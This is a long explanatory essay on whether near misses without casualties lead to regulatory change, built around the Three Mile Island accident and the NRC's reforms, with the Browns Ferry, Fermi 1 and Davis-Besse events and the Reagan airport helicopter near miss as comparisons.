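# Whether near misses without casualties produce regulatory change

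## What is a near miss, and what counts as regulatory change?

Governments write many of their safety rules after people have died. They also write some after events that killed nobody, but many more such events lead to no change in the rules. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down without injuring anyone, and US nuclear regulation changed more afterwards than after any other single event. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet almost collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, but the helicopter route stayed where it was until a collision in the same place killed 67 people in January 2025.

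The ranking of Three Mile Island comes from the *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, had not acted on a recommendation to move the helicopters after the 2013 scare at the airport. Only the airport scare was harmless, so comparing the two events cannot explain why one harmless event moves a regulator and another does not.

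### Near misses, accidents and precursors

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. *A Note on Definitions* (2004), from the National Academy of Engineering, describes one as an almost complete progression of events, in which one more event would have caused the accident. In 2013, for example, a jet came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

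A casualty-free accident does real damage but kills or seriously injures no one. Strictly speaking, Three Mile Island is one of these. A relief valve stuck open, the control-room instruments showed it closed, and the misled operators cut back the emergency water that the core needed. The accident destroyed a reactor that was almost new, as the industry's trade body acknowledges in the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The effect on health was tiny. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* the NRC estimates an average dose of about 1 millirem above background for the roughly 2 million people nearby, against about 6 millirem for a chest X-ray. (The trade body puts the extra dose to residents at nothing at all, which is a little more than the NRC's figure allows.)

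Three Mile Island was also a near miss compared with something worse, such as a large release of radiation. Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that supporters of nuclear power used this comparison to present the accident as a success for the plant's layers of backup systems. Critics could take the same facts as a sign of how close disaster had come. Almost any accident could have been worse, so near misses have to be defined by the damage an event actually did.

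A precursor is an event that reproduces part of the chain of failures leading to a later or possible disaster. The idea overlaps with the near miss, which the National Academy of Engineering treats as a particularly severe precursor. How wide to draw the circle is a matter of choice. The committee behind the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) deliberately took in all the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. The NRC uses a number instead. When something goes wrong at a reactor, its analysts estimate

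P(core damage | the events and failures that occurred),

the probability that the core would have suffered damage, given what had already happened. For equipment that turns out to have been broken while the plant ran normally, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage for as long as it lasted. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor at one in a million (10⁻⁶) and as a significant precursor at one in a thousand (10⁻³).

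One event on the list of significant precursors occurred at the Catawba 2 reactor in February 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power, and a breaker that failed to close kept an emergency generator from supplying its circuit for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. The list excludes Three Mile Island because core damage actually occurred there.

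Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, found that reporting duties in nuclear power, aviation and biological research all cover events that hurt nobody. In 2024, a Connecticut nuclear plant notified the NRC that its secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an impending meltdown. The OECD has a comparable category for AI, the "serious hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or other grave harms. Ortega objects that a company's staff could not quickly tell which events "plausibly" covers.

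A wide definition also includes many events. Shepardson reports that the NTSB counted 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which airliners and helicopters came too close to each other near Reagan airport, 85 of them close calls. No regulator could write a rule after each one, so most near misses lead to no rule change, and a few notorious examples of neglect are not enough to establish how often regulators respond.

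### Harm short of casualties

An event without casualties may cause financial loss, property damage, contamination or fear, or it may cause none of them. These effects often occur together. Three Mile Island had all four: the owners lost a reactor and faced a cleanup that ran until 1993, a little radioactive material escaped, and, by Ortega's account, the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation some 56 hours after the meltdown. An oil spill mainly causes contamination. A data breach or the near-failure of a large fund can cost money and cause alarm without physically harming anyone. The 2013 encounter at Reagan airport had none of these effects.

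This matters for the common comparison between Three Mile Island and the near misses that regulators ignored. Nobody died in any of them, but Three Mile Island also wrecked a plant and frightened the surrounding region, and either might explain the regulatory response. Catawba would be a fairer nuclear counterpart to the 2013 near miss, though probably few people outside the industry remember it.

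### Focusing events and policy windows

Before an event can change a rule, people with some power over the rule have to notice the event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland built a theory of what he called focusing events around this step in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In Birkland's definition, as quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and people can reasonably regard it as "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". The actual or potential harm affects a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

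The definition treats potential harm the same as actual harm, so an event without victims can qualify if it suggests that there could be some. An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about the likelihood of worse events. The timing condition is probably harder for near misses to meet. A close call that only a control tower or a plant's engineers know about does not qualify, however close it was. It may still reach policymakers later as part of a statistic, like the count of 15,200, but this literature calls such a statistic an indicator, a measure of a problem that builds up gradually.

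Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know how much attention an event will get until some time has passed. Attention alone is also not enough to change policy. John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream consists of problems competing for attention. The policy stream consists of solutions, which specialists have often worked out years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the parties in power and pressure from interest groups. When a problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly. DeLeo and colleagues add that, according to later research, a single event seldom opens a window, and experience of the problem has to accumulate first.

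The USA PATRIOT Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, shows how much it can matter to have a remedy ready. Birkland notes that the American right had wanted many of its provisions for years. A remedy was also ready at Reagan airport. According to the NTSB's final report on the 2025 collision, a working group of controllers formally proposed after the 2013 near miss to move the helicopter route east, over a highway and away from the approach to one of the runways. One member recalled being told that the route could not be removed, for reasons of security or the continuity of government. If that memory is right, the missing factor was political willingness.

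### A ladder of outcomes

"Regulatory change" can mean anything from a hearing to an act of Congress, and much of the disagreement over whether an event "changed anything" comes from conflating these outcomes. They can be roughly ranked.

| Outcome | Who must obey | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing or inquiry | Nobody | The NRC's special inquiry into Three Mile Island | NRC |
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody, though many may follow it | A chart of helicopter routes around Washington, 1986, after two aircraft almost met on takeoff | NTSB |
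| Agency order | The party it names | The FAA's ban on Army helicopter flights around the Pentagon, 2025, after a close call | Shepardson |
| Binding rule | Everyone in the regulated class | The NRC's fire-safety rules of 1980, after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant | Ortega |
| New institution | Depends on its powers | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after Three Mile Island | NRC |
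| Statute | Everyone the law covers | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill | DeLeo and colleagues |

Binding change means a statute, rule, order or licence condition that those regulated must obey. New institutions are harder to classify. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is the industry's own policing body, so its founding greatly changed how the industry behaved but did not in itself create a legal duty.

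Outcomes do not arrive in the order of the ladder either. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 2001 attacks, and the commission that investigated them came more than a year later. An outcome high on the ladder may also lack substance. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

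Voluntary guidance can also become something close to a rule. The 1986 chart came out of an incident in which controllers cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter for takeoff at about the same time. The airliner's captain braked and stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the Potomac, with no damage or injuries. The FAA described the resulting routes as recommended paths and stressed in its instructions that pilots followed them voluntarily. Yet the agreement between the control tower and the Army battalion involved in the 2025 collision made the chart's routes and altitudes compulsory unless controllers authorised something else, even though nobody had designed the routes to keep helicopters apart from airliners.

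### Did the event cause the change?

A rule that follows an event was not necessarily caused by it. It helps to check whether the change was already under way before the event, and whether the text of the change or the record behind it cites the event.

Three Mile Island shows why the first test is necessary. Ortega credits the accident with the NRC's resident inspectors, officials who work full-time at each plant. But according to the NRC's own history, that programme was first authorised in 1977, two years before the accident. After the accident, it was expanded to at least two inspectors per plant. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators in charge of nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974. Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but does not by itself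 create new policy. That seems right for much of the nuclear record, so the useful answer to the first test is often one of degree, stating whether the event started the change, widened it or only sped it up.

The second test catches coincidences, but it depends on the honesty and memory of whoever kept the record. For example, an outside review committee urged the NRC in 1978 to study precursors systematically, and the NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) attributes the programme to the 1978 recommendation. In its current description of the programme, the NRC also credits the report of its special inquiry into the accident, but that report appeared in January 1980, when the programme already existed. The report therefore cannot have prompted the programme,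 though the accident itself may well have pushed the NRC to act on the committee's advice.

The tests can also give different results for the same change. The 1986 helicopter chart does well on the second test because the NTSB investigated the takeoff incident and recommended a chart as a result. The PATRIOT Act was plainly a response to the 2001 attacks, but it does poorly on the first test because so much of its content predated them.

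Delay makes both tests harder to apply. In earlier work, Birkland looked for an event's effects in the following two years, which is sensible for measuring attention. But the fire rules that Ortega traces to Browns Ferry took five years and came through a research programme, so under a two-year limit that fire would have counted as producing no regulatory change.

An event may have had influence even if no record shows it. The NTSB could not obtain any document showing the controllers' requests to move the route at Reagan airport, or any reply to them, and knows about them only from interviews and testimony. After the 2025 collision, the FAA closed the stretch of route that the controllers had wanted to move, and in January 2026 it issued an interim rule restricting traffic around the airport. By either test, those changes are attributed to the collision, which killed 67 people, even though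 much of the remedy had come out of the near miss twelve years earlier.

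## What did the Three Mile Island accident change in US nuclear regulation?

In the two years after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC rewrote many of its requirements for nuclear plants, from control room instruments to operator exams. The evidence that the accident caused these changes is strong. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so the evidence is much weaker for the common claim that it ended reactor orders in the United States.

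### The accident

Of the plant's two reactors, Unit 1 was idle for refuelling and Unit 2 had held its operating licence for little more than a year. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault in the non-nuclear part of Unit 2 stopped the pumps that sent water to its steam generators, which draw heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But the products of fission keep decaying and producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and the pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, but it stuck open when it should have closed as the pressure fell.

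Because of the false valve reading, the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam. According to the NRC, they also had no gauge for the water level around the core, since the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, and it looked too full. Worried that it would fill completely, they cut back the emergency water flowing into the reactor. The pressure had dropped so far that the coolant pumps began to vibrate, so the operators switched them off. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated.

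About half of the core melted, but according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), nobody knew this for years. (Walker was the NRC's historian, but the agency had no say over the book's conclusions.) A few days after the accident, the NRC thought that between 2 and 15 percent of the core was damaged and that hardly any fuel had melted. In 1982, engineers lowered a small camera into the vessel and saw a void and a heap of rubble where the upper part of the core should have been. The first strong evidence of melting came in 1985, and the estimate did not reach one half until about 1988.

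The molten fuel flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, where the remaining water cooled the first fuel to arrive into a crust. This crust shielded the steel from the rest of the fuel. An international research project spent five years and $9 million studying the vessel but could not determine how close it had come to failing.

The people who rewrote the rules in 1979 and 1980 believed the core had been damaged but had not melted. Walker thinks that if officials had known about the melting during the crisis, they would have ordered a full evacuation, perhaps out to twenty miles.

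### Five days of alarm

The official message changed almost daily. On Thursday, officials told people near the plant that the danger to them was over. On Friday morning, the NRC's staff recommended an evacuation, and Governor Richard Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, far more than his advice covered.

On Saturday, attention turned to a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, had made rough calculations and worried that oxygen was collecting in the bubble, which could make it burn or explode. He told reporters that people within twenty miles might have to evacuate, and fear spread through the region.

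Walker traces the mistake to how the NRC's staff questioned outside experts. The staff usually planned for the worst case, so they assumed oxygen was present and asked how fast it would build up and what an explosion would do. NRC official Victor Stello asked instead whether free oxygen could form there at all. Experts quickly answered that so much hydrogen would prevent it. On Sunday, while President Carter was visiting the plant, the other four commissioners agreed that everyone within two miles should leave. That afternoon, Hendrie told them the bubble could not burn, and they dropped the idea.

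The worst fear that week was of an explosion, which was impossible. Nobody knew about the melting that had already occurred, so it caused no alarm. People were frightened largely because they saw the experts fail to work out what was happening. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, later said much the same about what had shaken the public most.

The accident's timing made the alarm worse. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near accident at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 cinemas 12 days earlier. In one scene, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. A national dispute over nuclear power had also been growing throughout the 1970s.

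Public support for nuclear power fell after the accident, though less than one might expect. In a New York Times–CBS poll, approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent just after the accident. Some of that drop may have come before the accident, since a Harris poll found a drop of only five points, from 57 percent in October 1978 to 52 percent. In a Gallup poll taken in the same weeks, 65 percent opposed closing all the reactors then running. With public opinion like this, the government could tighten the industry's rules without having to shut it down.

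### Did the accident kill anyone?

No worker or resident died at the time. Whether the radiation caused cancers later is harder to establish. The NRC puts the highest possible dose to someone at the edge of the site at less than 100 millirem, which is less than people in the area receive from natural sources in a year. In May 1979, a team from three federal agencies projected that the releases would cause about one extra fatal cancer among everyone living within fifty miles, though nobody would be able to identify the person affected.

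The longest study of deaths among the plant's neighbours somewhat supports the low estimates. Talbott and colleagues (2003) followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant until the end of 1998. They estimated doses from where people had lived and travelled in the ten days after the accident, and the average likely dose was about 10 millirem. Among white residents, who made up 97 percent of the group, deaths from all causes were 8 percent higher for men and 17 percent higher for women than in the three surrounding counties. Heart disease accounted for most of the difference. Cancer deaths were about 4 percent higher among men, which could easily be chance, and no higher among women.

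Radiation is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths, because the excess was largest among the people with the lowest estimated doses. However, men in the two higher dose groups died of cancers of the blood and lymph system at about two and a half times the rate of men in the lowest group. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the study did not correct for the many comparisons it made.

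*Cancer incidence among residents of the Three Mile Island accident area (2011)* examined new cancer cases from 1982 to 1995 and found no sign of an overall rise, but leukaemia was more common among men with higher radiation doses, though not among women. A second finding about blood cancers in men is more notable than one alone, but the two are not independent because both studies used the same state registry of residents.

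The main challenge to the official view came from a reanalysis of older data. Maureen Hatch's team at Columbia University had studied cancer among nearly 160,000 people within ten miles of the plant and found no convincing evidence that the accident had caused any. *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, by Wing, Richardson and colleagues, adjusted the same data for differences between neighbourhoods that existed before the accident. The researchers sorted 69 small areas into nine groups by estimated exposure. Lung cancers in 1981–85 rose from 0.43 times the expected number in the least exposed group to 2.34 times in the most exposed, and leukaemias rose from about half the expected number to about four times. When its own journal published the reanalysis in 1997, the federal institute NIEHS called the study controversial in *Three Mile Island Nuclear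 Accident Data Revisited* (1997).

The disagreement is mainly about the size of the doses. Hatch's team had also seen some links between exposure and cancer, but discounted them because the doses seemed far too small to matter. Wing and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular. They take the cancers as evidence that the doses were much higher than officials said, and cite studies of residents' chromosomes that imply doses several hundred times the official maximum. They also point out that a court order had largely barred the use of worst-case release estimates in the dose calculations for the original study, and had given an analyst chosen by the nuclear insurers' lawyers a say in how those calculations were done.

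The complaint about the court order is fair, but the larger conclusion is probably wrong. Federal helicopter crews began measuring radiation on the first afternoon and found that levels fell with distance, as expected. Most tumours caused by radiation take decades to appear, whereas these appeared within about seven years, though Wing and colleagues reply that damage to the immune system could act faster. In the longer follow-up by Talbott and colleagues, lung cancer deaths among men were furthest above normal in the group with the lowest estimated dose, the opposite of what we would expect if Wing and colleagues were right.

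A small question remains about whether the accident caused thyroid cancer. Penn State's *Possible correlation shown between TMI nuclear accident and thyroid cancers* reports that tumours from people who had lived near the plant had more of the molecular traits of radiation-induced cancer than other patients' tumours did. However, the samples were few and came from one hospital, and Penn State has also reported that people in the three ZIP codes around the plant did not develop more thyroid cancers or deadlier ones.

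The accident caused no immediate deaths. No consistent excess of cancer deaths has appeared in the decades since, but a handful of deaths among two million people would be too few to detect.

### The inquiries

President Carter announced an independent commission on 5 April 1979, while the reactor was still cooling. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House excluded anyone known for strong views on nuclear power. The commission had six months and a budget of about $1 million.

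The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. But it did not mainly blame the operators, who had received shallow training and worked in a control room where alarms sounded all at once and no instrument clearly showed the water level or the position of the valve. In the commission's view, everyone responsible for safety had focused too much on machines and too little on the people running them.

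In 1977, two years before the accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio halted a similar chain of events, and an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how the pressurizer could mislead a crew about the water in the core. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, both had the draft, but neither pursued it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and, above all, the NRC's attitudes.

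The NRC's own special inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, came to similar conclusions in January 1980. Although the NRC had paid the $3 million cost and lent many of the staff, Rogovin's team called the agency an organisation "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

The White House staff fully endorsed 38 of the Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations but rejected one of the most prominent. Both the commission and Rogovin's team wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter's advisers noted that the idea had no support among the key members of Congress. Carter instead strengthened the chairman's powers and removed Hendrie from the post. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed in the Kemeny Commission, but by then the NRC had suspended new permits and operating licences on its own while it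 decided what to change.

The recommendations that the NRC could carry out under its existing powers were generally the most likely to be adopted. In several cases, the NRC acted before the recommendations were made. A task force under Roger Mattson, an NRC official who had worked on the hydrogen bubble, started work in May 1979 and produced a list of urgent fixes in less than three months, well before either inquiry reported.

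### What plants had to do

The results fall on different rungs of the ladder of outcomes.

| Change | Place on the ladder | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan and NUREG-0737, 1980 | Staff documents, which took legal force through orders and licence conditions | Owners of running plants and applicants for licences |
| Emergency planning, 1980 | Binding rule | All plant owners, who needed help from states and counties |
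| Tougher licensing of senior operators | Licence requirement | Operators and their employers |
| Shutdown of Unit 1, 1979–85 | Agency order | The plant's owner |
| More resident inspectors | Agency programme | The NRC itself |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | New institution | Nobody by law, and in practice every nuclear utility |

The action plan combined the lessons of the various inquiries, and in NUREG-0737 the NRC told plant owners which of them it would enforce. Many of the technical items on Mattson's list addressed a specific failure on 28 March. Control rooms were to have instruments that directly showed the coolant level and the position of the relief valve. Plants needed better ways to control hydrogen and clearer rules about who was in charge in the control room. The NRC also installed a dedicated telephone line from every plant to its headquarters, because it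 had struggled during the accident to find out what was happening.

Training changed too. The NRC set stricter requirements for senior operators, made more use of simulators and took a larger part in monitoring exams. Some people also wanted it to set minimum educational requirements for operators, but this was more contentious, and the commissioners left it for further study.

The emergency planning rule had the furthest reach outside the plants themselves. The NRC drew two zones around each reactor, one of about ten miles where people might breathe or be directly exposed to radioactive material, and one of about fifty miles where food might become contaminated. From August 1980, it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. But a workable plan depended on state and local officials, and the NRC had no power over them. In July 1979, the Senate had three times narrowly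 refused to let it write plans for states that would not cooperate. Although the accident had hurt nobody, the rule therefore shifted considerable power to states and counties by giving them a way to block reactors they disliked. The industry had feared this, and the NRC acknowledged it.

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly out of self-interest. Within two weeks of the accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee, because another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. They also wanted to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) less reason to interfere in how they managed their plants. INPO opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200. It inspected and rated plants, and relied on embarrassment to make the worst ones improve. This could be effective. After it emerged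 in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had routinely slept on duty, the NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's board until it replaced the company's top managers.

Relations between the NRC and the industry also worsened. John Ahearne, who succeeded Hendrie as chairman, wrote ten years later that engineers on both sides had once settled problems comfortably between themselves, but that the relationship became adversarial and legalistic after the accident (Ahearne, 1989, *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident*). A ladder of legal outcomes does not capture this large change in how regulation works.

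### The cost, and whether plants became safer

The accident cost the plant's owner far more than the penalties did. The NRC cited the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, for 148 violations and fined it $155,000, which would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, of which shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two thirds. The undamaged Unit 1 stayed shut for more than six years, until October 1985, while residents fought its restart and the NRC investigated cheating on operators' exams.

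The cost to the rest of the industry is harder to separate from its other expenses. Walker writes that the new requirements added significantly to the cost of plants that were running or under construction, but gives no total. The industry recovered some of the money as plants went from producing power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s to about 70 percent a decade later, an increase Walker partly credits to the reforms.

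Safety also improved, at least by the measures the NRC tracks. According to the NRC's fact sheet, the average number of significant events per plant fell from almost 2.5 in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from more than 500 a year to about 50. These figures fit the view that the reforms worked, but they begin six years after the accident, so they don't show how much safer plants became immediately after it. They also don't show how much plants would have improved without the reforms as operators gained experience.

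### Which changes were already coming?

The accident almost certainly prompted the action plan, since the NRC named the plan after it. It is harder to say whether the same changes would have come without the accident, and the answer varies by change.

The case that the accident caused regulatory change is strongest for operator training and control rooms. Rogovin's team found that the NRC had "virtually ignored" these subjects, so there was no large programme ready to begin. The warnings from Davis-Besse and from Michelson show that the NRC could have acted earlier, but they do not weaken the case much, because the NRC had held them for more than a year with little effect.

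For other reforms, the accident mainly sped up or enlarged something that already existed. The resident inspector programme dated from 1977. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed emergency zones of ten and fifty miles in December 1978, which may be why the commissioners accepted them the following July with little discussion. The accident seems to have added the decision to make an emergency plan a condition of the licence. INPO, by contrast, was a new body that utilities could have founded at any time. They did so only when they saw that a badly run plant elsewhere could put them out of business.

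The accident started the reforms that dealt with people and sped up several that dealt with inspection and planning. This is a large effect for a single event, though "reshaped" suggests a more complete break with earlier regulation than there was.

### Did the accident end reactor orders?

According to the popular story, fear and new regulations after 1979 ended the nuclear industry's growth. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend a version of this story. They start from the old goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, argue that the accident halted the growth of the fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. If they were right, the response to an accident that killed no one would have led to an enormous number of deaths.

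The nuclear industry's troubles began before the accident, which makes it harder to argue that the accident was mainly to blame for them. Koomey and Hultman (2011) compiled the history of American reactors and found that orders had already slowed to a trickle. The last order came in 1978, the same year that a book appeared with the subtitle *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, report that 40 percent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

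Koomey and Hultman put most of the blame on economics. Utilities had planned their reactors for electricity demand that grew by about 7 percent a year, as it had until the early 1970s, but growth fell to about 3 percent after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then climbed to about 20 percent around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of plants that take many years to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, and in a competitive market investors rather than customers bear the risk of cost overruns. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island.

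The strongest evidence against the popular story is the lack of new orders, because an accident in 1979 cannot explain why utilities had stopped buying reactors several years earlier. The cancellations are weaker evidence. Koomey and Hultman also note that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, but a utility could have ordered a reactor in 1974 and cancelled it in 1982 because of the accident. Likewise, if 40 percent of cancellations came before the accident, it could still have caused some of the other 60 percent.

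The accident could still have made things worse for plants that were half built. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took noticeably longer to finish than earlier ones, and Koomey and Hultman suggest that these were far enough along by 1980 for new requirements to mean expensive rebuilding. They accept that the new rules raised costs and caused delays "to some degree", and that the accident damaged the industry's credibility. It may also have helped to prevent a recovery later, when demand and interest rates became more favourable, though we can't observe what would have happened without it. These effects are too small to support Poberejsky and Gex's estimate, which depends on the industry still being on its way to replacing fossil fuels in 1979. By then, its customers had all but stopped ordering reactors.

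## How did the same regulator respond to other nuclear close calls?

The NRC's responses to other close calls at American reactors varied widely. A cable fire in 1975 led to binding rules five years later. In 1977, a reactor in Ohio went through the same first stages as the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later, but no other plant got a useful warning. When workers found a hole in the top of the same Ohio reactor in 2002, the NRC took less than a year to order new inspections at plants across the country. These events are easier to compare with Three Mile Island than a near miss at an airport is, because they involved the same industry and regulator.

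### Fermi 1: a meltdown before the NRC existed

The earlier accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan is a weaker comparison because the regulator was different. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how these two jobs conflicted over Fermi 1. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported internally that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted the permit anyway, which set off a bitter dispute with the congressional committee that oversaw it. In 1957, Congress required the panel to review applications for power reactors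 and make its reports public.

On 5 October 1966, a loose metal plate in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit blocked part of the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The accident injured nobody, and almost no radioactivity escaped. The owners repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but it closed permanently two years later. Many people first heard of the accident in 1975 from John Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Detroit Edison replied with a pamphlet called *We Did Not Almost Lose Detroit*.

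The meltdown does not seem to have led to any industry-wide rule. One likely reason is that nearly all other commercial plants were cooled with ordinary water, so their owners could learn little from a blockage in a sodium-cooled reactor. The dispute over the permit changed the law more, although it involved no accident.

### The Browns Ferry fire

The NRC took over the AEC's safety work in January 1975. Two months later, on 22 March, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, igniting the foam seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours. According to the NRC, Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it with pumps meant for other jobs. What Is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* puts the core at about an hour from being uncovered. The NRC later estimated that, given everything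 that failed, the chance of core damage was 40 percent.

The public knew about the Browns Ferry fire from the start. Congress held hearings, and according to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, people grew more worried that year about the safety of operating plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* adds that a substandard arrangement at the plant had gone uncorrected for a year before the fire.

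Before writing a new rule, the NRC's staff issued detailed guidance in 1976 and 1977 on how to meet a general fire-protection requirement that had existed since 1971. Owners compared their plants with the guidance and spent about four years negotiating the differences. The NRC wrote some of the results into individual licences, so part of the change became binding plant by plant before there was a new general rule.

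The NRC issued the rule on 19 November 1980. According to the notice attached to its *Appendix R of 10 CFR Part 50* (1981), the general wording of the older requirements had caused disputes over which methods were good enough. Owners had to protect the cables and equipment needed to shut a reactor down safely, so that one fire could not disable both a system and its backup. One way to do this, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, was to keep the two sets of cables and equipment at least 20 feet apart. Plants also needed emergency lighting that lasted eight hours and a system that could catch oil leaking from the main coolant pumps even after an earthquake.

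Many owners complained that they had already made changes in good faith and would now have to pay for more. The NRC partly agreed and applied only three sections of the rule to equipment its staff had previously approved. For example, the staff had accepted fire-resistant coatings on cables at some plants but changed their minds after tests. The utility Connecticut Light and Power challenged the rule in court and lost. In 2004, the NRC offered owners an optional, more flexible rule that let them concentrate on the areas where a fire would be most dangerous.

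### Did Three Mile Island push the fire rule through?

The timing suggests that Three Mile Island helped prompt the NRC to write a rule. The agency had relied on guidance and negotiation for years, then proposed the rule fourteen months after the accident and finished it six months later. It allowed only about a month for comments. It originally wanted most of the work done by 1 November 1980, but the rule took effect after that date.

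The rule's contents suggest the opposite. They came from the guidance written after Browns Ferry and from disputes that the guidance had left unresolved. The NRC gave those disputes as its reason for acting. By the first test of causation, the change was well under way before March 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident may even have delayed the fire rule by keeping the NRC's staff busy. In May 1979, a man in Michigan wrote to the NRC to ask about nuclear accidents before Three Mile Island. The NRC replied a year later and apologized that its staff had been very busy with the aftermath of the accident (NRC, 1980).

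The regulatory change was therefore mostly a response to Browns Ferry. Three Mile Island may have made the commissioners more willing to overrule the owners on the last few disputes, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Without Three Mile Island, the NRC might have kept settling those disputes plant by plant.

### Davis-Besse, 1977: the warning that went nowhere

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the flow of water to a steam generator. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The operators mistakenly cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would later do with a reactor also designed by Babcock & Wilcox. About twenty minutes after the valve stuck, the Davis-Besse operators closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. Their reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power,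 so they had far more time than the Three Mile Island crew would have.

Several engineers understood how serious this was. The Kemeny Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found an internal memo in which a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered at full power. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. Michelson's analysis was a further warning. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated the event, but neither told other utilities what their operators should do.

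Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* defends the crew at Three Mile Island. He had unusually good reason to sympathise with them, because he was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the close call there. If the training was at fault, the NRC would have had to tell every utility with a similar reactor to retrain its crews, not just warn them about one plant's bad luck.

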